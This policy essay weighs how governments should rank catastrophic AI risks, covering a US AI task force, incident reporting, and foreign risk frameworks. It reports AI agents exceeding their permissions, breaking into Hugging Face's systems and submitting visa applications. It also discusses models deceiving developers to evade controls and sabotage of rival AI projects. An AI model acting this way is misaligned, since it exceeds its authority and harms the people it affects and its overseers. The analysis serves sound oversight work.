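Weitzman's main result, the dismal theorem, shows that the expected harm from a possible disaster can have no finite value, in which case ordinary cost-benefit analysis no longer works. This happens if nothing limits the damage and, as the disaster gets larger, its probability falls more slowly than the damage to people's welfare rises. Nordhaus, another climate economist, points out that the theorem needs both fat tails and strong risk aversion, so it does not apply to every catastrophe.

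Expected deaths cannot be infinite, because only about 8 billion people are alive. Weitzman accepts that firm knowledge of a limit on total damage avoids the problem. But he warns that when nobody understands the limit, the answer may depend heavily on where an analyst sets it. Suppose there is a 1% yearly chance of an event that kills at least 10,000 people, and events become ten times rarer with each tenfold increase in deaths. Every tenfold range of deaths then adds about 230 expected deaths a year. An analyst who stopped at 1 million deaths would report 460, while one who continued to 8 billion would report about 1,360. If events became only five times rarer with each step, every range would add twice as much as the one before, and the largest disasters would account for most of the total.

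This matters most for hazards whose harm has no clear limit. A regional blackout does limited harm because it stays in one area and engineers will eventually restore power. An epidemic or a nuclear war could spread much further, and nobody can place a confident limit on the harm from an AI system more capable than people. For hazards like these, analysts should report how much the total changes when they move the cut-off. If it changes a lot, the ranking depends on an assumption about events nobody has seen.

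Attackers, unlike storms, respond to defences. Suppose attacks on the grid cause 100 deaths a year and a programme blocks 40% of them, but half of the blocked attackers turn to hospitals and do as much harm there. The programme then averts 20 deaths a year instead of 40. An analyst who multiplies threat by vulnerability as if they were independent will miss this effect, because attackers look for weak targets. Measures that limit the consequences of attacks lose less of their benefit when attackers switch targets, since a shared repair crew or a stock of medicine is useful wherever they go.

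Hazards can also occur together, so scoring them separately can understate the harm. Arnscheidt, Beard and colleagues (2025), in *Systemic contributions to global catastrophic risk*, describe a thought experiment with 100 ladders leaning against a wall. Tying them together makes each one less likely to fall, but if any do fall, they all fall. Connections between countries and systems similarly help with small shortages but let large failures spread. Suppose that two hazards each have a 1% yearly probability and kill 10,000 people alone, but 100,000 if they strike together and overwhelm the hospitals. A list that scored them separately would show 100 expected deaths a year for each. Their combined total is about 208 if they are independent, but 1,000 if the same event always sets off both.

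Arnscheidt and colleagues prefer to describe global catastrophic risk as a single risk to which many hazards and weaknesses contribute. This usefully corrects lists that treat each hazard separately, though a budget office still has to divide its money among programmes. The researchers suggest looking for leverage points, where a small intervention has a large effect, and give access to computing power for AI as an example. They acknowledge that nobody has yet compared such points across the main sources of risk.

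Yearly figures can understate harm that lasts a long time. Arnscheidt and colleagues use the term latent risk for a danger that today's choices create but that becomes active only under later conditions. A power company that scraps its manual controls may run safely for years before its automation fails and it needs them. After a large enough catastrophe, people might also lack the equipment or knowledge to rebuild, so two disasters with the same immediate death toll could have very different long-term effects.

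Delay is more valuable when a decision can't be reversed. Suppose that postponing the open release of a model for a year would cost users $100 million, and that testers would have a 10% chance of discovering a dangerous ability in that time. If nobody can recall the model and the ability would do $5 billion of damage, waiting saves an expected $500 million and is clearly worth it. If the developer could withdraw the model quickly and limit the damage to $500 million, waiting would save an expected $50 million, which is less than the cost of the delay.

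### Choosing without agreed probabilities

Arnscheidt and colleagues describe global catastrophic risk as a case of deep uncertainty, in which people do not know, or cannot agree on, the possible outcomes or their likelihoods. Robust decision-making, a method that researchers at RAND helped develop, is meant for such cases. Analysts test several plans against many possible futures instead of looking for the best plan under one set of probabilities. They look for the conditions in which each plan does badly, revise the plan to cope with them, and test it again. The federation's booklet similarly recommends policies that work across a range of futures and state their assumptions openly.

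In the worked example, the last column compares each plan with the best one available in the same future and gives the plan's weaker result.

| Use of $1 billion | Deaths averted a year if loss of control is at 0.01% | The same at 1% | Weakest result, as a share of the best available |
|---|---|---|---|
| All on pandemics | 500 | 500 | 10% |
| All on loss of control | 50 | 5,000 | 10% |
| All on the shared cause | 330 | 2,310 | 46% |
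| Half on pandemics, half on loss of control | 275 | 2,750 | 55% |

Splitting the money is never the best choice, but it always achieves at least 55% of what the best choice would. It might also be easier to defend politically, since officials who disagree about loss of control would each see some money go where they wanted it.

The split is safer, but it may avert fewer deaths on average. If the two probabilities were equally likely, it would avert about 1,513 a year, around 1,000 fewer than spending everything on loss of control. The choice of plan also depends on how poor performance is measured. If the measure is how many fewer deaths a plan averts than the best plan would, spending everything on loss of control is the most robust choice, because its largest shortfall is 450 deaths a year, compared with 2,250 for the split. The choice of futures matters just as much. Someone who thinks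 1% is absurd could leave it out, and the pandemic programme would then be the best option by a wide margin. Robust decision-making therefore still requires judgements about probability, since an analyst makes one when deciding whether to include each future.

The method is most useful for narrowing a disagreement. In this example, the loss-of-control measure has a higher expected value than the pandemic programme if the chance that 1% is the right figure exceeds about 9%. Two officials who put that chance at 20% and 60% can therefore fund the same measure without settling their disagreement. A third who puts it at 2% would not support that choice, but all three now know that they need evidence on whether the chance is above or below 9%, which is much easier to determine than the exact probability of a catastrophe.

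## What do governments put first?

Most government lists of AI dangers include cyberattacks and biological weapons, but governments rarely state which danger comes first. The United States, the European Union and China each name several hazards without ranking them. The British government ranks national risks but leaves AI out of the scoring. A planner therefore has to infer a government's actual priorities from the binding duties it places on companies, the deadlines it sets for officials and how it spends its money.

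### The Super Intelligence Force

President Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force to coordinate federal AI policy, on 4 October 2026. Despite its name, it deals with AI in general, not only with systems more capable than people. Five days earlier, Trump had ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" wherever the law allows. The order's text, as published in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'*, gives the new term the same legal meaning as the old one. The Force's tasks come from the charter it adopted at its first official meeting on 15 October.

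Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs the group. The vice chairs are Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC); Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. Vice President JD Vance and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth are also members, according to Hindustan Times, while former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice and investor David Sacks take part from outside. The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

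The Force has 120 days to report. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, counts them from the adoption of the charter, which gives a deadline of 12 February 2027. At its first meeting the Force agreed to ask the president's science advisers for a study of AI risk in three areas:

- cybersecurity and critical infrastructure
- biosecurity and dual-use applications, meaning those with both peaceful and harmful uses
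- model control and accountability

The charter has a wider scope. N1's *Trump formirao posebne "Snage za superinteligenciju"*, a Croatian report based on a copy that Politico obtained, lists financial services, energy, transport, agriculture and emergency services, with special attention to biosecurity and the water supply. Water is a sensible choice because many small suppliers have no security staff. The Force must also report on civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the effects of excessive regulation. Wiles can extend its work or hand it to another agency.

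The Force lists cybersecurity first among its three study areas, but the list is not a ranking, and the Force has not published a method for comparing them. In an early judgement in December, its members repeated the government's view that recent discoveries by AI companies posed no immediate and widespread threat to encryption. The government was also urging a quick move to stronger encryption methods. Both positions make sense if switching takes years.

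The Justice Department has set up a linked task force with a narrower focus. The National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) describes a memorandum of 13 October that concentrates on misuse by foreign states, criminal organisations and fraudsters. Prosecutors are well suited to such cases, but less so to an accident in which nobody broke the law.

### What the companies promised

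The Force builds on the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page voluntary agreement that Trump and technology executives signed on 29 September. RedState's *Trump Officially Inaugurates New Era of Super Intelligence* (2026) reproduces its four commitments. Each company will monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, have an internal team check its controls, hire an independent auditor, and have a committee of independent directors oversee the work. The controls must cover cyber, biological and chemical threats and keep models from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways.

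RedState lists eight corporate signatories, including Amazon and Microsoft. El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?* lists only Google, xAI, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI. The shorter list is more likely to be right, because the same six companies attended the follow-up meeting on 3 December, with SpaceX representing xAI.

That meeting produced dates, which Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* sets out.

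| Date | What the companies agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form the internal team, hire the outside auditor and announce a process for putting controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum standards for internal controls; aim to hold the first board committee meeting |

The auditors will therefore start a month before any minimum standards exist for them to check. RedState's writer, who spent 30 years in regulated industries such as medical devices, noticed the missing standards in September. Without a common standard, an auditor can confirm that a company follows its own procedures, but not that those procedures are good enough.

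The Accord appears to have no legal force, but it might have some indirect effect. The FTC can act against companies that deceive the public, so a signatory that falsely claimed to be keeping its promises could face legal action, though one that openly withdrew probably would not.

### How would compulsory incident reporting work?

Clayton calls incident reporting a central priority. Michael is responsible for building a system through which AI companies would warn the government early about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (ways to bypass a model's safeguards). Under its charter, the Force is also to consider whether reporting should become a legal duty, according to Hindustan Times. Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026) adds that the Force will look at what the government can do under its existing powers.

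A law would first have to define an incident. California's definition is narrow, because three of its four kinds of "critical safety incident" require actual harm, such as a loss of control that causes death or injury. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody, so OpenAI would have had to report it only if it fell into the fourth category, which could be disputed. A federal law should include near misses, especially any case where a model enters an outside system without permission.

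The deadline for reporting an AI incident can depend on how serious the harm is. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, asks developers for a first report within 2 days of learning that a model may have caused serious and irreversible disruption to critical infrastructure. They have 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harms. Early reports will contain mistakes, so the code lets developers add details later. Fast reports are mainly meant to help other possible victims. MeriTalk reports that the government told Anthropic to help those affected repair their systems after the discovery of the visa applications that its agents had submitted.

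Companies also need a reason to report. A company that cares only about money will report if qF > c, where q is the chance that the government would find out anyway, F is the fine for silence, and c is what reporting costs in lawsuits, bad publicity and delay. California's highest penalty is $1 million per violation. If the chance of discovery is 10%, the expected fine is $100,000, which is much less than a delayed release would cost. The EU can fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide turnover. For a company with $40 billion in revenue, the maximum fine is $1.2 billion, or an expected $120 million at the same chance of discovery.

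Regulators can also raise q or lower c. Outside auditors and protection for whistleblowers raise q by making discovery more likely. American aviation lowers c by protecting people who admit mistakes. NASA has run a confidential reporting system since 1976, and pilots and controllers who use it to report their own unintentional mistakes can usually avoid a penalty. AI companies might report more near misses if the reports stayed confidential and could not be used as evidence against them in court. The protection should not cover a company that ignored repeated warnings, or the law would weaken the liability that Clayton wants to enforce.

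The staff would not cost much. If developers reported 1,000 near misses a year and each report took an analyst two days, nine or ten analysts could handle them. Writing the rules may take longer than hiring the analysts. In 2022 Congress required operators of critical infrastructure to report major cyber incidents within 72 hours, but the requirement could not take effect until the cybersecurity agency issued detailed rules, which it had still not done at the end of 2025.

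### Can a task force replace enforceable rules?

Democrats in Congress are skeptical. Representative Lori Trahan objected that the Force had no lasting strategy backed by Congress, and Representative Josh Gottheimer asked whether it would produce real protections or only publicity. Trahan's objection is hard to answer, because Wiles can extend the Force but the next president can abolish it, and a company can leave the Accord whenever it likes.

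The administration replies that binding rules could make the country lose its lead. The White House's June 2026 executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, credits American leadership partly to the refusal to burden companies with regulation, but it also accepts that advanced AI raises new national security questions. Clayton argues that not being first would increase the risks from adversaries. In MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*, Kupor warns that an American slowdown would not stop other countries. He also wants the government to verify companies' safety claims instead of waiting for them to report on themselves.

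This argument is reasonable against a long pause but weak against a duty to report, because a report does not stop a company from training or selling a model. Clayton's preferred examples also support such a duty. He has praised the risk models that financial companies developed with the Federal Reserve and the Securities and Exchange Commission, which he used to chair, but both regulators have legal powers over the companies they talk to. Since December 2023, the commission has required listed companies to disclose a serious cyber incident within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors.

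Kupor proposes instead to enforce existing criminal and civil laws. The News International's *Scott Kupor reveals how the ‘Super Intelligence’ task force will push AI…* reports that legal experts have doubts, because legislators did not write product-liability and anti-hacking laws with AI models in mind. Hacking laws, for example, usually require intent, which is hard to prove when a company's AI agents broke in against its wishes. Existing law can punish some failures afterward, but it does little to ensure that the government learns of them in time.

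Congress may act anyway. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin sees signs that large majorities in both parties could support incident reporting. Democrats will have at least 250 House seats and 56 Senate seats. If all of them voted for a bill, it would need four Republican senators to overcome a filibuster, and 11 Republican senators and up to 40 Republican representatives to override a veto. Wiblin, who campaigns for stronger rules, admits that an override would be difficult at today's level of concern. It looks more realistic to attach a reporting duty to a spending or defence bill that the president needs to sign.

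### The lists in Europe, China and Australia

The EU has the strongest binding rules for developers of general-purpose models. Its AI Act requires the makers of the most capable models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks and report serious incidents, and the European Commission has been able to fine them since August 2026. Companies can sign a voluntary code of practice as one way to show that they comply. Meta refused, but companies that don't sign must still obey the Act.

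The code specifies four systemic risks:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- loss of control
- cyber offence
- harmful manipulation, meaning the use of AI to change people's beliefs or behaviour on a large scale

A signatory has to analyse all four risks and look for others. It then divides each risk into tiers, decides which tiers it can accept, and releases the model only if every risk is acceptable. Each risk is judged separately, so a model's safety against cyber misuse cannot offset a serious biological danger. This method suits a regulator deciding whether to allow a product, but it doesn't help a finance ministry choose between spending on vaccines and spending on repair crews. Another limitation is that the developer still sets the tiers.

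China's AI Safety Governance Framework comes from a national standards committee and does not bind companies. The second edition, published in September 2025, covers faults in the technology, dangers in its use and wider effects on society. The risks it lists include loss of control, cyberattacks and help with nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons. It also proposes five grades of risk, based on a system's purpose, level of intelligence and scale of use. China's binding rules concentrate more on content, data and network security. Its revised national emergency plan of February 2025 also mentions AI security, so AI is, at least on paper, among the emergencies that officials prepare for.

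Australia has taken a lighter approach. Its government proposed mandatory guardrails for high-risk AI in 2024, but its National AI Plan of December 2025 relies mainly on existing laws and regulators. The new AI Safety Institute will study what models can do and the harms they cause in use. It can advise regulators but has no power to stop a model's release.

### How a national risk assessment scores a hazard

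Unlike these lists, the British National Risk Register puts hazards on a common scale. For each of 89 risks in the 2025 edition, officials describe a reasonable worst case, which is a severe but plausible version of the risk. They rate its likelihood on five levels, from below 0.2% to above 25%, and its impact from 1 to 5, based on deaths, economic cost, damage to essential services and other harms. A pandemic falls in the 5–25% likelihood band and has the highest impact rating.

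Officials estimate the likelihood of deliberate attacks over two years and of other events over five, so an attack and an accident in the same band can have annual probabilities that differ by more than a factor of two. A 15% chance over two years is about 7.8% a year, while a 15% chance over five years is about 3.2% a year.

AI has no separate score in the register. The government treats it as a chronic risk, meaning a long-term problem that changes other risks rather than a single event. This follows the distinction between a cause and a hazard, but the register's broad bands, like those of any risk matrix, can hide how much risk AI adds. If AI doubled the chance of some attack from 0.3% to 0.6%, the attack would stay in the 0.2–1% band. The top impact level covers everything above about 1,000 deaths, so an attack already in that level would stay there even if AI made it deadlier. Officials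 could fix much of this problem by publishing two estimates for each hazard, one with AI and one without.

In the United States, the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022 required something closer to a ranking of the largest dangers. RAND's resulting assessment considered AI alongside nuclear war, severe pandemics, sudden climate change, supervolcanoes, and asteroids and comets. Geologists and astronomers can estimate how often supervolcanoes erupt and how often asteroids and comets hit Earth. RAND had no comparable record for AI, and largely described it as something that could make other catastrophes more likely or weaken the institutions that deal with them. That approach was sensible in 2024, but it gave officials no estimate of AI risk to compare with other risks.

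The Act also calls for a strategy to protect civilians, an exercise to test it, and a new assessment every ten years. That interval is reasonable for supervolcanoes but far too long for AI, since the 2024 assessment came before AI agents broke into other organisations' systems. Updating the AI chapter every year would cost little and could draw on the incident reports that Michael is preparing to collect.

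### What recurs and what is missing

| Jurisdiction and instrument | AI hazards named | Responsible body | Method of ranking | Does it bind? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US: Super Intelligence Force study | Cyberattack and infrastructure failure; biological and other dual-use dangers; loss of control | The Force, under the Director of National Intelligence | None published | No |
| EU: AI Act and code of practice | Weapons of mass destruction; loss of control; cyber offence; harmful manipulation | AI Office of the European Commission | Separate tiers for each risk, set by developers | The Act does; the code is voluntary |
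| UK: National Risk Register | AI as a chronic risk that affects other entries | Cabinet Office | Likelihood and impact for acute risks; none for AI itself | No |
| Australia: National AI Plan | Dangers from models' capabilities; harms in use | Industry department and AI Safety Institute | None | No, though existing laws apply |
| China: AI Safety Governance Framework | Misuse for weapons and cyberattacks; loss of control; harm to society | National cybersecurity standards committee | Five grades, by purpose, intelligence and scale | No, though separate rules on AI services do |

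Loss of control now appears on the American, European and Chinese lists. This is a notable change for the United States, where some of the president's supporters still dismiss the idea. Townhall says claims about imminent rogue-AI attacks are often closer to science fiction than to the current state of the technology. Yet the first case the Force dealt with publicly was the visa applications. The lists' agreement is only modest evidence that they are right, because governments read the same research and copy one another's categories.

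The largest omission is accidents in a government's own use of AI. None of the lists treats a false missile warning or a mistaken attack by an AI-assisted weapon as a separate hazard, and the EU's Act excludes military systems. The American government deals with part of this elsewhere. In June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Secretary of War 90 days to update the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons and ordered yearly reviews of it. But the Pentagon has also told its leaders to put speed before perfect alignment, so somebody outside it should compare these dangers with the others. The Force could do so, since Hegseth and Michael both sit on it, although their membership also gives the Pentagon a say in any criticism of itself.

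The charter also omits concentration of power, which the Delphi panel ranked among the most serious risks. The section on civil liberties comes closest to covering it. An intelligence chief who reports to the president is badly placed to investigate whether AI gives the president or the intelligence agencies too much power. Congress, the courts or an independent inspector would be better suited to do so.

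American policy mostly treats competition between AI developers as a race to win, while the experts on the panel saw it as a cause of danger. Both can be right, but a government that considers only the risk of losing will tend to undervalue measures that slow every company equally.

### Do budgets match the lists?

Britain spends far more on testing AI than its risk register would suggest. AISI's budget is about £66 million a year, and in 2025 it had more than 100 technical staff. In 2024 Congress gave its American counterpart, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, up to $10 million. Britain's figure is more than eight times as large, though its economy is about an eighth the size of America's. Australia has committed A$29.9 million to its institute. The comparison with America is rough because American intelligence agencies and national laboratories also test models, and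 their budgets are partly secret. Even so, a centre with $10 million would find it hard to verify the claims of six companies, which is what Kupor wants.

The United States spends much more on cybersecurity, which fits the order of the Force's study, where cyber threats come first. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps protect power and water companies, had a budget of about $2.9 billion in 2024, but it lost roughly a third of its staff in 2025. In August that year, the health department also began winding down 22 projects on mRNA vaccines, worth nearly $500 million. These vaccines are among the fastest to design against a new virus. Both cuts were made before the Force existed and for other reasons, but they weakened defences in the first two of its three areas.

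The next budget will be a better test of the government's priorities than the Force's report. By law, the president's request to Congress is due on the first Monday in February, which in 2027 falls 11 days before the Force's deadline. The Force's recommendations will come too late for the request unless it is delayed, as it often is. Kupor has said the Force will seek contingency funding but did not name a sum. Officials who expect the Force to recommend an incident-reporting office or more inspectors should put a provisional amount in the request now, or the new work may have to wait another year for money.

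## What are the rival cases for what should come first?

The Super Intelligence Force will have to advise on how to divide money and attention among dangers, and people who know the subject would give it at least six answers. Some would start with misuse, some with loss of control, some with the government's own AI systems, and some with general readiness for surprises. The Trump administration puts America's lead over its rivals first. A sixth group thinks security agencies overlook an important danger, the harm that the state itself can cause. Many people hold more than one of these views. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, for example, has co-written both a plan for defending against hostile uses of AI and a strategy for deterring rival superpowers.

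### The case for misuse

People who put misuse first point out that terrorists, criminals and hostile states already want to do harm, so their case doesn't depend on proving that AI systems will develop dangerous aims of their own. The main defences against pathogens and intruders are also well known.

Philip Zelikow, a historian who directed the commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001, comes close to this view. In an interview with the Hoover Institution about a report he wrote with Schmidt and others, he distinguishes testing commercial AI products for catastrophic dangers from finding out "what the worst people in the world could do with frontier AI". An adversary might train a model for purposes, and on data, that no company would use, so tests of commercial models could miss the danger. Zelikow wants government scientists to work out the worst attacks first and develop countermeasures,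 using the companies' computing power and skills. He does not want to ban research, and thinks a ban would probably be futile. He takes no side on whether AI could go rogue, saying only that the government should evaluate the threat.

Under this view, most of the budget would go to DNA screening, disease surveillance, the protection of small utilities and a classified research programme. The research would itself be risky, because a model trained to plan attacks could be stolen. In 1978 smallpox escaped from a laboratory in Birmingham, England, and killed a medical photographer, and a stolen model could do far more damage.

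More seriously, a planner who looks only for hostile people will miss accidents. Nobody at OpenAI wanted its agents to attack Hugging Face. Supporters can reply that many defences work whoever or whatever is attacking. A misaligned agent that tried to obtain a pathogen would have to get past the same DNA screening as a terrorist, and fixing a software flaw keeps both out. This is a good reply for screening, software updates and spare parts, but it fails for measures aimed at particular people, such as vetting customers or prosecuting criminals, because these don't stop a developer's own agents.

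### Loss of control and the lack of a second chance

People who put loss of control first argue that a country can recover from most attacks and learn from them, but might never regain control of AI systems that had become more capable than people and resisted correction. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares take the most extreme position, calling for an international halt to advanced AI development in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). In October 2025, the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio were among those who signed a public statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe and the public supports it. The Dispatch's *Look Before We Leap on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) makes the milder argument that officials should take precautions against the worst outcomes even though nobody knows whether artificial general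 intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches human experts at a wide range of mental work, is possible.

This position costs governments relatively little. They would pay for inspectors, alignment research and ways to check that other countries were keeping an agreement. The larger loss is the benefits that people would miss or wait longer for. Suppose a two-year halt would cost the world $1 trillion a year, and loss of control would kill a billion people. At $10 million a death, that loss is $10,000 trillion, so the halt would break even if it lowered the probability of losing control by 0.02 percentage points. But if the halt let a less careful developer take the lead and raised the probability by the same amount, it would add $2 trillion in expected losses to its own $2 trillion cost. With stakes this large, whether a halt makes the world safer matters much more than what it costs.

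Slowing AI could slow alignment research too, because alignment researchers need capable systems to study and may need them as assistants. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) sets out this objection, although it opposes racing. The incidents of 2026 weaken the objection for now. Existing models already behave in ways their developers cannot fully explain or prevent, so researchers would have plenty to study during a halt.

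In 2023 more than 1,000 technology leaders signed a letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training models larger than GPT-4. Egan and colleagues at CNAS argue that the United States would have given up major breakthroughs if it had agreed. They overstate the loss, since such a pause would have delayed most of those breakthroughs instead of preventing them. But their example does show a weakness in the case for stopping early. The models that followed GPT-4 did not cause a catastrophe, and people who call for a halt at every new level of capability will usually be wrong, even if they are eventually right.

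### Fixing the government's own systems

Few people explicitly argue that safe integration should come first, but several arguments about military AI lead to that conclusion. Khlaaf and West want weapons and command systems to meet the strict limits of traditional safety engineering. Jackson warns that damaging AI incidents may become a persistent part of life. In that case, he argues, the value of AI will depend on how far its benefits exceed the damage from accidents, misuse and wider disruption.

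The main attraction of this position is that a government can act on it alone, without an agreement with China or a new theory of how AI systems form goals. Most of the spending is on realistic tests, exercises in which the AI fails, manual backups, and staff with the time and authority to disagree with a machine. Some of this spending would reduce the danger of nuclear war.

Critics could say that this mistakes the risks that are easy to reach for the most dangerous ones. An American order does not cover a Russian warning system, a hospital's software or an AI company's research cluster. Supporters can answer that governments are also customers and could make proper testing a condition of contracts like those the Pentagon awarded to leading AI companies in July 2025, worth up to $200 million each. This would help most with products built for the military. It would give the government less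 influence over the companies' main business, since Meta, Amazon, Google and Microsoft alone expected to invest as much as $320 billion in AI in 2025. Safe integration therefore has a strong claim on a defence ministry's budget, but a weaker one on the budget of a whole government.

### Preparing without knowing the threat

Many planners doubt that anyone can predict which AI danger will arrive first. Egan and colleagues would build three capacities that are useful against most of them:

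- situational awareness, the ability to detect new AI capabilities and understand what they mean for security
- policy agility, the ability to change rules quickly
- incident response, the ability to contain a serious incident and learn from it

Their most specific proposal on awareness is to give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's AI testing body, $59.2 million a year and have it lead federal work on AI risk. The money would pay for 100 staff at $342,000 each including overheads ($34.2 million), $20 million of contracts, grants, events and travel, and $5 million of computing power. The staff would include ten cyber specialists and ten biologists. The budget assumes salaries of $190,000, while OpenAI was offering $200,000–370,000 plus shares for a similar job, so the centre might struggle to hire the people it needs even with the full amount.

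To make policy more agile, a working group led from the White House would write playbooks listing the legal powers the government could use against each danger. It would also report to Congress, quarterly at first. Egan and colleagues note that an ordinary federal rule can take two to three years. Even the administration's AI Action Plan took 180 days, during which the length of software tasks that AI could complete nearly tripled.

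For incident response, they propose an AI Security Review Board with full-time members and the power to demand evidence. They base it on the Cyber Safety Review Board, which in a 2024 report blamed a Chinese intrusion into government email on a "cascade" of avoidable errors by Microsoft. That board relied on part-time members, could not compel companies to cooperate, and completed only three major investigations before the administration dismissed its members in early 2025.

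Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reach a similar conclusion from a different premise. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) compares AI to electricity, which took decades to transform the economy because factories had to reorganise around it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly too, especially where mistakes are dangerous, which would give institutions time to adapt. They also doubt that developers can prevent misuse by making models refuse harmful requests. A request for a persuasive email can look the same whether it comes from a salesman or a fraudster, so email filters and alert staff are better placed to stop the fraud. They therefore favour resilience over restricting who can have powerful models. They argue that restriction would leave society dependent on a few companies, whose failure would affect everyone.

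In September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor replied to critics who had taken "normal" to mean unimportant. They said they meant neither mundane nor predictable, and that past general-purpose technologies had caused great upheaval. Two months later they published a list of shared views with Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, who had written *AI 2027*, a scenario of extremely fast progress. Both sides agreed that AI would be a normal technology until it could do nearly everything people can, and that a system with those abilities would not be normal if it arrived soon. This narrows the dispute to how soon such a system will come and whether institutions would notice in time.

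Some later evidence counts against the claim that AI adoption is slow, such as the rapid growth in users of the Pentagon's AI platform. But Narayanan and Kapoor had already warned against measuring adoption by counting users. They cited a 2024 survey in which about 40% of American adults had used generative AI, though it assisted with at most 3.5% of all working hours. The number of decisions people leave to AI would be a better measure, but the Pentagon has not published that number.

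General preparedness is weakest against a disaster that leaves no time to respond or nobody to recover. It can also become an excuse for avoiding choices, since policymakers can write a response plan for every danger without funding a vaccine against any of them. Egan and colleagues can reply that awareness gives warning, and that long programmes have to start on early evidence. Narayanan and Kapoor would add that concentrating AI in a few hands to prevent an unlikely disaster makes likelier disasters worse. These replies are convincing for most cyberattacks and accidents, but both assume that society will survive the first serious failure.

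### Staying ahead of rivals

Two very different strategies start from rivalry between states. One is the Trump administration's, which seeks a broad American lead in AI research, computing, adoption and exports. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 calls it "imperative that the United States and its allies win this race". Vice President JD Vance warned in Paris that year that a restrictive approach would paralyse one of the most promising technologies in generations. On this view, the leader sets the world's standards and equips its armed forces first, while heavy regulation at home helps China. The plan favours data centres, faster adoption and limits on rivals' access to advanced chips. It also directs the government's testing centre to evaluate frontier models for security risks, so the administration's aims include security testing as well as speed.

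Supporters often point to Europe as a warning. Egan and colleagues report that European organisations contributed just under a fifth of notable AI models in 2021 and 5.2% in 2024. But the EU's duties for makers of general-purpose models began only in August 2025, so they cannot have caused the decline directly. Older rules on data and digital markets may have contributed, along with scarce investment and higher American salaries.

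Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum examine a narrower claim, that a country should try to reach AGI before anyone else. The claim rests on four assumptions: AGI is feasible soon, it would give its owner decisive power over others, national security depends on who gets that power, and rivals are racing or soon will be. If racing didn't reduce safety, each country would do better by racing, whatever the other did. They object that racing makes several independent catastrophes more likely, including misaligned AI and a preventive war, and that these would hurt the winner too.

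The first two rows of this table use their illustrative payoffs, which they intend only as a rough order of preference. The last two rows subtract an invented 1.5 from both countries' payoffs for each country that races.

| Cost of danger per racing country | Country's choice | Payoff if rival holds back | Payoff if rival races |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Hold back | 3 | 0 |
| None | Race | 4 | 2 |
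| 1.5 | Hold back | 3 | −1.5 |
| 1.5 | Race | 2.5 | −1 |

With the added cost, each country does best by copying the other. When that cost is between 1 and 2, each country's choice depends on what it expects the other to do, so leaders who announce that a race is inevitable may cause one, while credible inspections could prevent it. If the cost rose above 2, holding back would be better whatever the rival did. The administration can reply that it has to plan for a China that is already racing, which would make racing the right choice, as the table's last column shows. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubted in 2025 that an AGI race had begun, and they argue that America's behaviour affects whether China joins one.

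The second strategy accepts the rivalry but rejects a bid for dominance. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect that any great power would sabotage a rival's attempt to build superintelligence rather than risk being dominated. They call the resulting stand-off Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Sabotage could range from secretly spoiling a training run to physically damaging a data centre. A state that expected sabotage would have little reason to start such a project. A government that adopted this strategy would spend on intelligence about foreign projects, on cyber forces able to disrupt them, and on keeping advanced chips and dangerous models away from terrorists.

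Researchers at RAND doubt that the threat would work. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) assess the proposal in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, and one of the three later wrote in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that its basic threat is not credible, because neither country could do enough damage without nuclear weapons. A developer can restart a spoiled training run from a saved copy, so sabotage would do less lasting damage than a nuclear attack on a city. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* adds that each side would need to know how far the other had got. It might miss a real breakthrough, or mistake ordinary work for one and launch a needless attack that could start the war deterrence is meant to prevent.

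Hendrycks and his co-authors say they are not calling for attacks but describing a situation that may soon exist, as Cold War strategists described theirs. A later defence, *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), argues that states would be tempted to sabotage one another anyway, so they would do better to agree on measures to stabilise the stand-off. This is a fair answer to the charge of warmongering but a poor one to the problem of seeing what a rival has built. If sabotage is likely to hit the wrong target, the threat of it gives states little reason for restraint.

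*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) suggests an alternative that also draws on the Cold War. A nuclear power whose submarines could survive a first strike did not have to fire at the first warning. Similarly, a country whose AI industry and society could withstand an attack or a rival's breakthrough would have less reason to panic. This seems the safer of the two ideas, because no one has to judge correctly when to attack.

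### When the state is part of the danger

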